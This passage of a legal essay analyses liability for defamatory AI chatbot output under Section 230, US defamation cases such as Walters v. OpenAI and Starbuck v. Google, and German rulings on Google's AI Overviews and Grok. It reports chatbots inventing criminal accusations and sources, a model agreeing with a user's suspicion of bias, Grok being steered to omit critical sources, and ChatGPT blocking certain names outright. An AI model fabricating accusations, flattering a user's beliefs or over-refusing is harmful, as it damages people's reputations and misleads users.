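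If the chatbot itself counted as the other provider, the company would be immune for everything its own model wrote, and nobody could sue the model. Volokh objected in a 2023 paper that this would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Miers also rejects the idea. In her view, chatbots are tightly controlled systems that express their developers' "own editorial framing". Her description fits an answer given under an instruction like Grok's better than it fits a mistake that nobody at the company foresaw, but the company's role in creating the text does not depend on whether it foresaw the words.

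### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks about a senator, and the chatbot accurately quotes two sentences from a newspaper's website. The newspaper provided the information, and the chatbot has done roughly what a search engine does. In October 2025 an Illinois court applied Section 230 to articles that appear when people search for a man's name on Google. Goldman argues that third-party content remains third-party content "throughout its life cycle", whatever a service does with it. The company therefore has good protection for the quotation, but not for the sentences the model writes around it. Courts don't always protect people who republish third-party content, however. In July 2025 a Texas appeals court declined to find that Section 230 protected a man who had republished a news story about the politician Fred Frazier. Frazier said the man had republished it under a damaging headline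 after the broadcaster had issued a corrected version.

A summary is harder to classify. Crowell & Moring warn that a summary of user reviews may count as new content. In 2025 a federal court in California held that LiveRamp, a data company, was itself a provider of the profiles it had compiled from records of people's activities. But the statute expressly covers software that digests content, and a faithful summary adds nothing unlawful to an accusation the newspaper had already made. The example of the deleted "not" suggests a sensible place to draw the line. If the article says that prosecutors investigated the senator and the summary says that they convicted her, the model has added the defamatory part. Courts will probably disagree about the summaries in between, such as one that leaves out her denial.

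The case against Section 230 protection is clearest when a chatbot invents an accusation, because the company cannot name another provider, such as a newspaper or blogger, as the source. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) discusses why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. The company would have a better argument if the user had typed the accusation and asked only for better grammar, because the model would then have added nothing defamatory.

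The last kind is an answer slanted by a political instruction in the system prompt. Often the company needs no immunity, because a slanted opinion is not a legal wrong. Nobody could have sued xAI for defamation over Grok's statement that electing more Democrats would be detrimental. The instruction matters when the answer also contains a false statement of fact. If a developer instructed its model to describe a party's candidates as corrupt, and the model then falsely wrote that one of them had taken bribes, the instruction would resemble the menus on Roommates.com, because it would connect the company directly to what made the answer unlawful.

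Choosing which sources to carry is ordinary publishing work, so Section 230 protects an instruction to leave some out, such as Grok's February 2025 instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump, as long as the remaining text belongs to somebody else. A company whose chatbot quoted only friendly newspapers might keep its immunity for the quotations. But Grok was writing its own sentences, so xAI would probably have had no immunity with or without the instruction. Steering therefore affects immunity most for quotations and summaries, where the company had a reasonable claim to it in the first place.

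### *Anderson v. TikTok*

One appeals court has adopted a rule that would weaken the Section 230 defense even for quotations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which she had seen in a user's video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reasoned from *Moody* that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts. It concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for the speech of others.

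Goldman calls the ruling "bonkers and pernicious". The main objection is that Section 230 exists to protect choices about other people's material. If making a choice turned that material into the platform's own speech, the statute would protect only services that made no choices, which is close to the *Prodigy* rule that Congress wanted to abolish. Orrick read *Moody* the opposite way in *Ryan*. He thought the claims that Section 230 barred would probably also fail under the First Amendment.

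The Third Circuit's supporters can answer that the mother sued over the decision to send a dangerous video to a child, a decision TikTok alone made. That describes her case fairly, but it would also fit most complaints about a recommendation. The federal appeals court in New York had ruled the other way about Facebook's suggestions in 2019, and Seeborg protected Meta's amplification of the penny-stock ads in *Suddeth*.

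*Anderson* changes little for text a model composes, because the developer already has trouble showing that someone else wrote it. But if the developer's instructions determined which newspapers a chatbot quoted, a court that followed *Anderson* could treat that selection as the developer's own speech. The developer would find this hard to dispute if it had claimed its model's answers as protected expression.

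### Bills to exclude AI

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it in the Senate, and Hawley still calls for repealing the whole statute, according to Fortune (2025). Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told the magazine that Hawley had acted because he expected courts to extend immunity as far as they could, for instance by calling an algorithm "content neutral".

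Congress had not enacted an exclusion by August 2026, when Crowell & Moring still described the question as open. Since then, courts have shown little sign of the generosity Walke described, so a bill like Hawley's would probably make no difference to an accusation that a chatbot invented. It could matter for quotations, summaries and answers that a user had manipulated a model into producing. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion partly for this reason and partly because smaller companies might withdraw useful services if they could not bear the risk.

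### Does losing immunity bring back the Prodigy problem?

If courts hold that Section 230 never covers text a model composes, that would not by itself punish developers for adjusting their models. A developer that trains its model not to accuse politicians of crimes would have no immunity, but neither would a developer that did nothing. The careful developer would probably face fewer suits, because its model would make fewer accusations. Prodigy was worse off, because its moderation made it lose a protection that CompuServe kept.

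Courts might give partial immunity only to "neutral" models. For the strongest claim to immunity, Crowell & Moring advise companies to avoid "prompt design, rewrites, and defaults steering outputs based on their content". An instruction to favour one party would go against this advice, but so would an instruction to give both parties' best arguments or to leave out unproven accusations against candidates. The developer with the best claim to immunity would then be one that had never tried to influence its model's politics. Courts can avoid this result by keeping to the test from *Roommates.com*, because an instruction to leave out accusations contributes nothing unlawful.

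The statute's protection for good-faith moderation would help little here. The Daily Journal article argues that this protection applies only when a platform moderates someone else's content, so it would not cover what the company's own system creates. Few developers would need it anyway, since people rarely have grounds to sue because a chatbot withheld an accusation.

CompuServe's problem is more likely to return. Without immunity, a complaint about one false answer may give the company the knowledge that makes it liable for the next. CompuServe could delete a post, but a model may repeat a false answer in different words. To prevent that, the developer has to filter the model's answers or retrain the model, and neither method is certain to work.

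A company might hope to avoid such knowledge by leaving everything to software. Meta argued in *Bouck* that it had not known what was in the ads because its review was largely automated. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on". Goldman criticises him for passing too quickly over when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The ads in *Bouck* were also obviously absurd, since a famous bank strategist appeared to promise daily returns of 30 to 40 per cent, so the reasoning may not extend to a plausible falsehood about a senator.

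## When does a false answer count as defamation by the company?

Without Section 230, a company whose chatbot falsely accuses someone must defend itself under ordinary defamation law, as a newspaper would. The rules vary by state, but the person accused must generally show that readers would take the words as fact, that someone else received them, that the publisher was at fault, and that the words did harm. Judges developed these requirements for publishers whose employees, unlike a chatbot developer's, read the words before publication.

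### The elements without a human author

Only a false statement of fact can be defamatory. "The senator took a bribe" is either true or false, while "the senator is a disgrace" is an opinion. The test is what a reasonable reader would understand, so whether anyone means anything by a chatbot's sentences matters less here than in the First Amendment debate. A fluent paragraph with a date, a court and a newspaper citation looks like fact. It is harder to say whether a notice that AI can make mistakes changes how a reasonable person reads it.

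In defamation law, publication means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it is about. Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper article, which is printed the same for everyone, but a chatbot writes each answer for one user and may word the next one differently. A politician who types in her own name and gets a false accusation has shown that the model can produce it, but not that anyone else has seen it. The company's records could show whether anyone else has.

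The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and the Supreme Court soon extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court added that a publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness is not enough.

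Courts decide what a company knew by looking at what its people knew. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper had run an advertisement with factual errors, some of which its staff could have found by checking articles in its own files. The Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for the publication knew of the errors. By the same reasoning, a developer does not know that a senator is innocent merely because its training text includes an article about her acquittal.

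Employees can still have a state of mind about a sentence that none of them wrote. They may have instructed the model to produce it, or learned that the model was producing it and left the model running. Otherwise they usually know only that the model's output is sometimes made up.

The remaining element is harm. Many states presume that an accusation of crime damages a reputation, a doctrine called defamation per se. That presumption suits a newspaper story better than a chatbot answer that only one user saw and may not have believed.

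### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, who hosts nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights, brought the first American suit of this kind to reach a ruling on the evidence. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he supplied a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access. After several more attempts, he received a summary that described the lawsuit as being about embezzlement by Mark Walters, whom it identified as the foundation's treasurer. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, realized within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

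OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output was not a publication. Judge Tracie Cason refused without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so other courts can learn little about publication from her refusal. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when one side must win. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), sets out her grounds.

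Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link. Its training data ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and did not believe this answer.

AEI compares OpenAI's argument to the defence of a parody advertisement about the preacher Jerry Falwell, which no reasonable reader could have taken as fact, and concludes that OpenAI was asking users to treat ChatGPT's output as fiction. OpenAI's argument is weaker than the parody defence because readers can see that a parody is absurd, but a general warning doesn't tell them which of a chatbot's sentences is false, and people use chatbots largely to find things out. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman writes that if disclaimers are enough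 to defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot". The ruling can be read more narrowly, because Riehl already had the real complaint, while most people who ask about a politician have nothing comparable to check the answer against.

On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false answers, and Walters did not rebut this. Walters argued instead that it was negligent to release a program that OpenAI knew would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that under such a rule a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", however careful it was. That is a good answer to so broad a claim, but a better-prepared plaintiff might ask why the software did not look for a source before calling someone a criminal.

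Commentators disagree about the effects of her approach to negligence. AEI thinks it gives every developer a reason to try to reduce falsehoods. Goldman worries that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, in effect sets the standard courts will judge it by, and that smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard.

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and that he had not proved actual malice. He had no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this answer would probably be false. So knowing in general that a model makes mistakes does not amount to actual malice. That seems right, since every newspaper editor also knows that some articles will contain errors.

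Finally, Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual damage, which rebutted any presumption of harm. He couldn't get punitive damages under Georgia law either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. A state trial judge's ruling in such a weak case does not bind other courts, and it is little guide to how they would treat a plaintiff who had warned the company and suffered harm.

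### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee, says he warned Google about its chatbot Bard. By his account, Bard linked him in December 2023 to a well-known white supremacist, whom Claims Journal (2026) identifies as Richard Spencer, and produced arguments for Starbuck's execution when asked. He complained publicly on X that month, tagging Google and its chief executive, and again in February 2024. A Google employee exchanged emails with him, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received two more notices from him, on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

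Starbuck sued in Delaware that October, having already settled a similar dispute with Meta. He based the case on 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault and stalking, claims that he had a criminal record and had pleaded guilty to a shooting, and four claims that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck said that all of this was false and that the software had also invented its sources. Google did not contend in court that any of the outputs were true. A Google spokesman said that the claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, but that does not explain the 22 outputs from 2025.

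Starbuck also used the chatbot's words as evidence. He alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was calling the software a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to believe it on these two points.

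On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss and let the whole case proceed. A Delaware judge deciding such a motion must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Starbuck needed to show only that he could conceivably win, which is less than the plausible claim federal courts require. Google suggested that defamation suits deserve a stricter test because they threaten free speech, but Adams found no Delaware ruling that had adopted one.

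Adams applied this low standard to the figure of 2,843,917 users. She thought it at least possible that Google's AI tracked what it told people, had counted correctly, and had given the number without Starbuck manipulating it. If so, she could infer that some of those users had received some of the 22 outputs. Starbuck also said that two people had approached him in 2025 about accusations they had seen, and Adams held that he did not yet have to name them.

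The number deserves little trust, because a language model has no access to its company's usage records unless someone connects it to them, and it can make up a seven-digit figure as easily as it can make up a criminal conviction. The "admission" of political bias deserves little trust either, because a model can't normally inspect the decisions its engineers made, and it often agrees with a suspicion expressed in a question. Adams called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational" but would not reject it without evidence because, if it were true, Google would have acted deliberately.

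The notices are the stronger part of the claim. The two from summer 2025 came before all 22 outputs. Neither side had given them to the court, so Adams did not know which accusations they covered. She reasoned that they might have listed the same accusations and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, who might have been able to act but did nothing. Google replied that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers weren't among those responsible for the outputs, because managing an AI product is a team effort. If later courts agree, a company that leaves complaints with its legal department will find it harder to defend itself by saying that its engineers never knew.

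Adams also accepted Starbuck's allegation about invented sources as some support for actual malice, because courts have long treated fabrication that way. The inference makes sense for a reporter, who knows he made up his source, but it is much weaker for a language model, which can invent a citation without anyone at the company knowing.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Cason had ruled after seeing the disclaimers and hearing from witnesses. Adams had no evidence of what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or who saw them. She also noted that a plaintiff in Delaware does not have to prove that the recipient believed the accusation. On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, applied and that it did not presume harm. Adams held that his alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough under either state's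 law.

The ruling settles little about AI and defamation. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claims are viable. She did not decide what effect disclaimers have, who at Google counts as responsible, or whether anyone engineered a bias. Starbuck must still prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people who approached him would probably have to give their names and testify.

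### Keene, Wolf River and Battle

A federal judge in Illinois has since allowed a similar claim to proceed, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September. The plaintiff, James Keene, once worked undercover for the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. He says that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Judge Thomas Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene too must prove actual malice. Google again relied on a disclaimer, but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether it had appeared.

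Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, concentrates on notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He says he complained three times in 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, and that a summary in July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". The return of the same accusation a year later is much better evidence of recklessness than the new one, because Google wouldn't obviously learn from a complaint about a false murder conviction that its software would also falsely call him a gun dealer.

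Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers. According to Wolf River, none of the pages Google cited contained this claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as "considerably stronger" than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and can point to lost business. In March 2025, one customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract over the accusation, even though the chief executive had assured the customer that it was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

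Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. By early December, no court had ruled on the accusation itself. If Wolf River is a private plaintiff, it could win compensation by proving negligence, and a court would then have to decide how much care a developer owes. Cason barely had to consider that question, because Walters had offered no evidence on it.

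*Battle v. Microsoft* will probably never produce a court ruling on whether Microsoft is liable for Bing's false answer. Jeffery Battle, a businessman who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, sued in 2023 because Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who went to prison after trying to join the Taliban. Each half of the summary was roughly true of one of the two men. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, where decisions are usually private and do not guide other courts. Companies may keep more such cases out of court by requiring arbitration in their terms of use, but only when the person suing has accepted those terms. UTS (2026) reports that a Munich court has held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews in a preliminary ruling.

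### One accusation, three degrees of fault

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a fictional Senator Hale and reads that she pleaded guilty to taking a bribe in 2019. No prosecutor has ever charged her, but the voter believes the answer and repeats it to his neighbours.

If nobody had warned the developer, Hale would almost certainly lose. Its employees would have known that the model sometimes invents crimes, but not that it had invented this one, and the *Walters* court found that kind of general knowledge insufficient. If the chatbot had instead accused Hale's plumber, the plumber would need to prove only negligence. He could ask what the developer did to stop its model from inventing criminal convictions, but he would still need evidence that a reasonable developer would have done more.

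Suppose Hale's lawyer had written to the company a month earlier, quoting the question and answer and enclosing records that showed no such case. The employee in charge of such complaints agreed that the accusation was false but closed the file without acting. The answer to the voter was arguably a new publication, and by then the employee knew the accusation was false, so Hale would have strong evidence of actual malice. Her case would be weaker if the letter had contained only a denial, since politicians also deny true accusations and a publisher need not believe them. It would also be weaker if engineers had tried to block the accusation and it had come back in different words, because a failed attempt to fix the problem does not show indifference.

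Even without a warning, the developer could be liable if it had instructed the model to disparage Hale. If an employee put the bribery claim in the system prompt knowing it was false, the company would be in much the same position as a newspaper that had printed the lie. Hale's lawyers could read the instruction instead of having to find out why the model produced the accusation.

An instruction that only told the model to "disparage Senator Hale" is harder to judge. Newspapers are free to campaign against a senator, and hostility is not actual malice, although Adams lists motive as evidence that can help prove it. But whoever wrote this instruction asked for damaging material about a particular person from a program known to invent facts. A jury could reasonably conclude that he had serious doubts about the truth of the results. He would be much safer if he had also told the model to criticise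 only her voting record and to cite a source for every claim.

The company might answer that the employee had acted without approval, as xAI did about two of Grok's prompts in 2025. A court would then have to decide whether he was one of the people responsible for the publication. Anyone who can change what millions of users read looks responsible in practice, but the company would argue that he had bypassed the people who were actually responsible.

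### A duty to act on notice

In his 2023 paper on "large libel models", Volokh proposed a rule for the second of Hale's situations. Someone who discovers a false accusation would tell the company exactly what the model wrote and why it was wrong. The company would then have to take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it. If the company did nothing, a public figure could use its inaction to prove actual malice. The rule needs no new statute because it applies the existing definition of actual malice to a publisher that keeps producing the same statement.

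Developers already run software that checks finished answers for some kinds of harmful content. Volokh thought they could respond to a complaint by adding a check for the specific accusation about that person, without retraining the model. He recognised that such a filter would miss some versions of the accusation. The duty would require only a reasonable effort to keep it from returning.

One objection is the cost of handling complaints. Chatbots have more than a billion users, and anyone whose name appears in an answer could complain. The developer would have to read each complaint, decide whether the chatbot's statement is false and, if so, write a filter that also catches paraphrases. A newspaper can ask its reporter where the facts in an article came from, but a developer has no reporter to ask. Large companies can afford this work more easily than small ones. A developer that has released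 its model for anyone to download also can't add a filter to copies running on other people's computers.

The other objection is that companies will block too much. The easiest way to stop a model from making false statements about a person is to stop it from mentioning that person. Late in 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped expose. The block stopped the false claim, but it also prevented users from learning what Hood had really done, or anything about other people with his name.

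The danger is greater with politicians, because some will complain about accusations that are true. A senator under investigation could send a company a denial, and a cautious company might remove any mention of the investigation from its chatbot's answers. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court cited this risk of needless deletion as one reason to read Section 230 as barring liability even after notice.

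The actual malice standard is part of the answer, because a company that checks the complaint and honestly believes the accusation is true does not have actual malice, even if the company turns out to be wrong. Courts could also require a complaint to include the exact words, the question that produced them and evidence that they are false, all of which Hale's lawyer supplied. That would discourage baseless complaints but not eliminate them, since a company may still find it cheaper to block a name than to rely on winning in court.

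### Who benefits from not looking?

The judges in *Zeran* pointed out that liability after notice can also revive Prodigy's problem, because a service that screens its own material learns of more defamatory posts. Suppose a developer asks its model about 500 candidates before an election and finds false criminal accusations against twelve of them. If it releases the model without correcting those answers, the test report can be used against it, as a failed neutrality test can under the FTC's theory. The report would be evidence that the developer knew about the false accusations, which Walters didn't have in his case.

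Under the Supreme Court's decision in *St. Amant*, failing to investigate is not reckless in itself, but there is an exception for a publisher that deliberately avoids the truth. The Court applied that exception in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) to a newspaper that had not interviewed a key witness or listened to a tape that could have disproved its story. A developer might fall within the exception if it cancelled the candidate test because its lawyers feared the results, but probably not if it had never thought of testing.

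Companies face a similar temptation internally because the knowledge must belong to the people responsible for the publication. A company could have its testers report false accusations to a team that has no say over releases, so that the people who approve a release can truthfully deny having known. Adams's reluctance to separate Google's lawyers from its engineers makes this riskier, but she ruled only on what was possible.

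The negligence standard gives developers a reason to test their models for false accusations. OpenAI won on negligence in *Walters* because it could show what it had done to reduce errors, and a developer that ran no tests would have little to show a jury in a case like Wolf River's. A developer also can't know in advance whether its model will defame a senator or a solar company. If it fixes the false accusations it finds, testing for them does little to weaken its defense in court and may prevent a suit.

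Defamation law doesn't directly reward political neutrality, because a slanted opinion is not defamatory. A developer worried only about lawsuits could test what its model says about small businesses, which often have to prove only negligence, and leave out politicians, who have to prove actual malice.

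## Why did a German court call the output the company's own words?

American defamation law requires a plaintiff to prove that someone at the company was at fault. A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement even if no one was at fault, so German disputes over chatbots are mainly about whose statement it is. The most detailed answer so far comes from the Munich Regional Court I, which issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 over its AI Overviews. A preliminary injunction is a quick order based on provisional evidence.

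### Two publishers and other companies' scams

The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" when someone typed the company's name. In January 2026, two overviews for that search began with "yes". Together, they contained claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, billed people after phone calls that never happened, and kept changing names to avoid being identified, along with advice to readers on how to respond.

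Both cited a law firm's article as their first source, but the article was a warning about other companies and did not mention the publishers. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court found that those customers were complaining about service and deliveries, not about unknowingly subscribing.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers demanded that Google sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the text. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary, but the judges disagreed because Google had not signed the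 promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the claims.

### From search result to statement

Under German law, a search engine that lists other people's pages is only indirectly responsible for them. The search engine has to act once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). A company that makes a statement itself is directly responsible. Google argued that it was only indirectly responsible, much as an American company might invoke Section 230.

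The court rejected this partly because the overviews answered the question in original wording and arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used. It also considered Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges gave the most weight to the fact that the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

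In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that search engines have no general duty to check what they list. It reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can manage with links alone and Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. Holding Google liable only for obvious violations would also have left some victims with nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false claims. Volokh makes much the same objection to letting Section 230 cover claims a chatbot invents.

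Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared users who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews carried no hint that they might be unreliable, and the judges added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every link. In *Walters*, OpenAI won with a similar argument, but ChatGPT had given its user several warnings.

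The court said a company might have to check an answer only after a complaint, but did not decide this because the publishers had complained twice. This makes it less clear what Google owes someone who has not complained.

### An opinion that nobody held

If the overviews were Google's own statements, some might be protected as its opinions. The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects the free expression of opinion. The judges classified the most damaging sentence, that the publisher was known for dubious practices, as an opinion because they could not separate its factual claims from its judgments. German courts protect opinions whether or not they are reasonable, but balance that protection against the reputation of whoever is criticised.

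Google lost that balancing for two reasons. The opinion depended on a false fact, the supposed connection with the other companies. It had also come mainly from an AI, so the judges saw it as the product of an algorithm and not as a conviction that people at Google had formed. They thought Google offered AI-assisted search primarily as a business and only secondarily, if at all, to take part in public debate. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* concludes that this lowered the weight of Google's interest in expression. That interest still carried some weight. On freedom of opinion grounds, the court refused to ban an unflattering conclusion that readers might have drawn but that the overviews had not stated.

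Under the Munich ruling, a company is responsible for its model's words when they do harm but can hardly defend them as its opinion. These conclusions are consistent because the judges based responsibility on Google's control of the system, and the strength of its protection on whether a person held the view. A factory owner is likewise responsible for smoke without meaning anything by it, but banning an opinion also affects the people who might have read it. Article 5 separately protects their right to inform themselves from generally accessible sources, but the court weighed only Google's interests against the publishers'. An American company could at least try the listeners' rights argument that Character Technologies made in *Garcia*.

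The remark about algorithms may not have changed the result, because a columnist who condemned the publishers over the same mix-up would probably have lost too. It would matter more for an opinion based on true facts. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that a minister missed half of the votes in parliament, and adds that she is lazy. A columnist could safely write that. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the chatbot's developer would have weaker protection, and the judges did not have to decide whether that protection would be enough.

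### Grok and Campact

Eight months earlier, the Hamburg Regional Court had dealt with a more political accusation. On 6 August 2025, Grok told a German user of X that several organisations depended heavily on state funding. It included Campact, a political campaign group, and said that much of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September, the court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg (2025)).

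The judges held that xAI had adopted Grok's replies as its own by presenting them on an account it ran. They did not accept that readers discount a statement because a machine wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, and the court thought this would make users especially inclined to believe them. Under the FTC's theory, the slogan "truth-seeking" would count against xAI in a similar way.

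xAI could not escape by being a foreign company either. As Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes, the court had jurisdiction because the post was in German and addressed German users, not merely because people in Germany can open X.

The order is a weak precedent because the court gave its reasons in a few short paragraphs and held no hearing, and xAI, which had to show that the claim was true, submitted nothing to support it. The court also didn't have to decide whether xAI had steered Grok against campaign groups, since the claim was unlawful whether or not anyone had intended it.

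### Stopping a statement or paying for it

Campact would probably have lost in the United States. A court would likely treat a prominent campaign group as a public figure, so Campact would have to prove actual malice, and probably no one at xAI knew about the reply before Grok posted it. Campact would normally also have to prove that the claim was false, whereas German law requires the speaker to prove a factual claim true if it damages a reputation. Google lost several points in Munich because of this rule, as it could not show that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. The publishers lost on the claim that they worked with a debt collector because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and they had not disproved it.

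The German plaintiffs got less than a winning American plaintiff would, because an injunction pays them nothing and a claim for damages in Germany would again require intent or negligence. If Google repeats the banned claims, a court can fine it up to €250,000 per violation, payable to the state, but only if the company was at fault. A developer that had built a serious filter could therefore still defend itself if a paraphrase got through. American judges, by contrast, very rarely ban a statement before trial, because the First Amendment treats such an order as advance censorship. Starbuck, for example, is still waiting for a trial on his claim for damages.

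The German procedure can be fast. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who learned from a colleague on 28 August 2026 that Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in full paragraphs, said he had been suspended from his post and had a criminal conviction. The software had confused him with another former professor. He wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. On 24 September, the Aachen Regional Court banned the statements, relying on the Munich ruling.

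The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they wrote would have concluded that the statements were false. They were right about this doctor, but the method is unreliable in general because chatbots tend to agree with people who contradict them. A chatbot might also agree with a politician who objected to a true report.

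### The Berlin disagreement and the appeal

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin Regional Court II described the same Google product differently in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode answered requests for "fragrance twins" by listing cheap imitations of its brands. The court rejected the company's application. The judges thought that an ordinary user understands the generated text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content. They also found that Google does not steer what the text says, which depends on what other people have published. Nothing suggested that Google favored its advertisers' websites.

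The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls this the opposite conclusion, and the two courts contradict each other about what users understand. They disagree less about control than it seems. Munich held that Google controls the system, and Berlin held that Google doesn't choose each answer, but both can be true. The cases also raised different questions. Berlin applied trademark law, where the test is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and the websites Google summarised had actually compared the perfumes. A later court could follow both rulings by treating invented claims as Google's and faithful summaries as the websites'.

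Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. No appeal decision had been reported by early December. Preliminary cases like this one can't go past the regional appeals court, so the Federal Court of Justice would have to settle the question in another case.

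In May, an appeals court in Hamm ruled against a beauty-treatment company over what the chatbot on its website had said. Vetrugno reports that the court gave leave to appeal, so a higher court may hear the case. It concerns the business that used the chatbot, so a ruling might not settle the developer's liability.

### What would a developer do with political answers?

Under the Munich approach, a developer gains little by not testing its model's output. Ignorance is no defence to an injunction, because the claim doesn't require fault. For the same reason, a test report that would help an American senator prove actual malice adds little to such a claim in Germany, though it could still hurt the company in a suit for damages. On the whole, a developer would do well to check its model's output about politicians and campaign groups against the cited sources, and to answer lawyers' letters promptly.

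The company could also avoid the risk by having the model show links or decline to discuss named people. It has a stronger incentive to block too much in Germany than in the United States, because in Germany it has to prove that a damaging claim is true.

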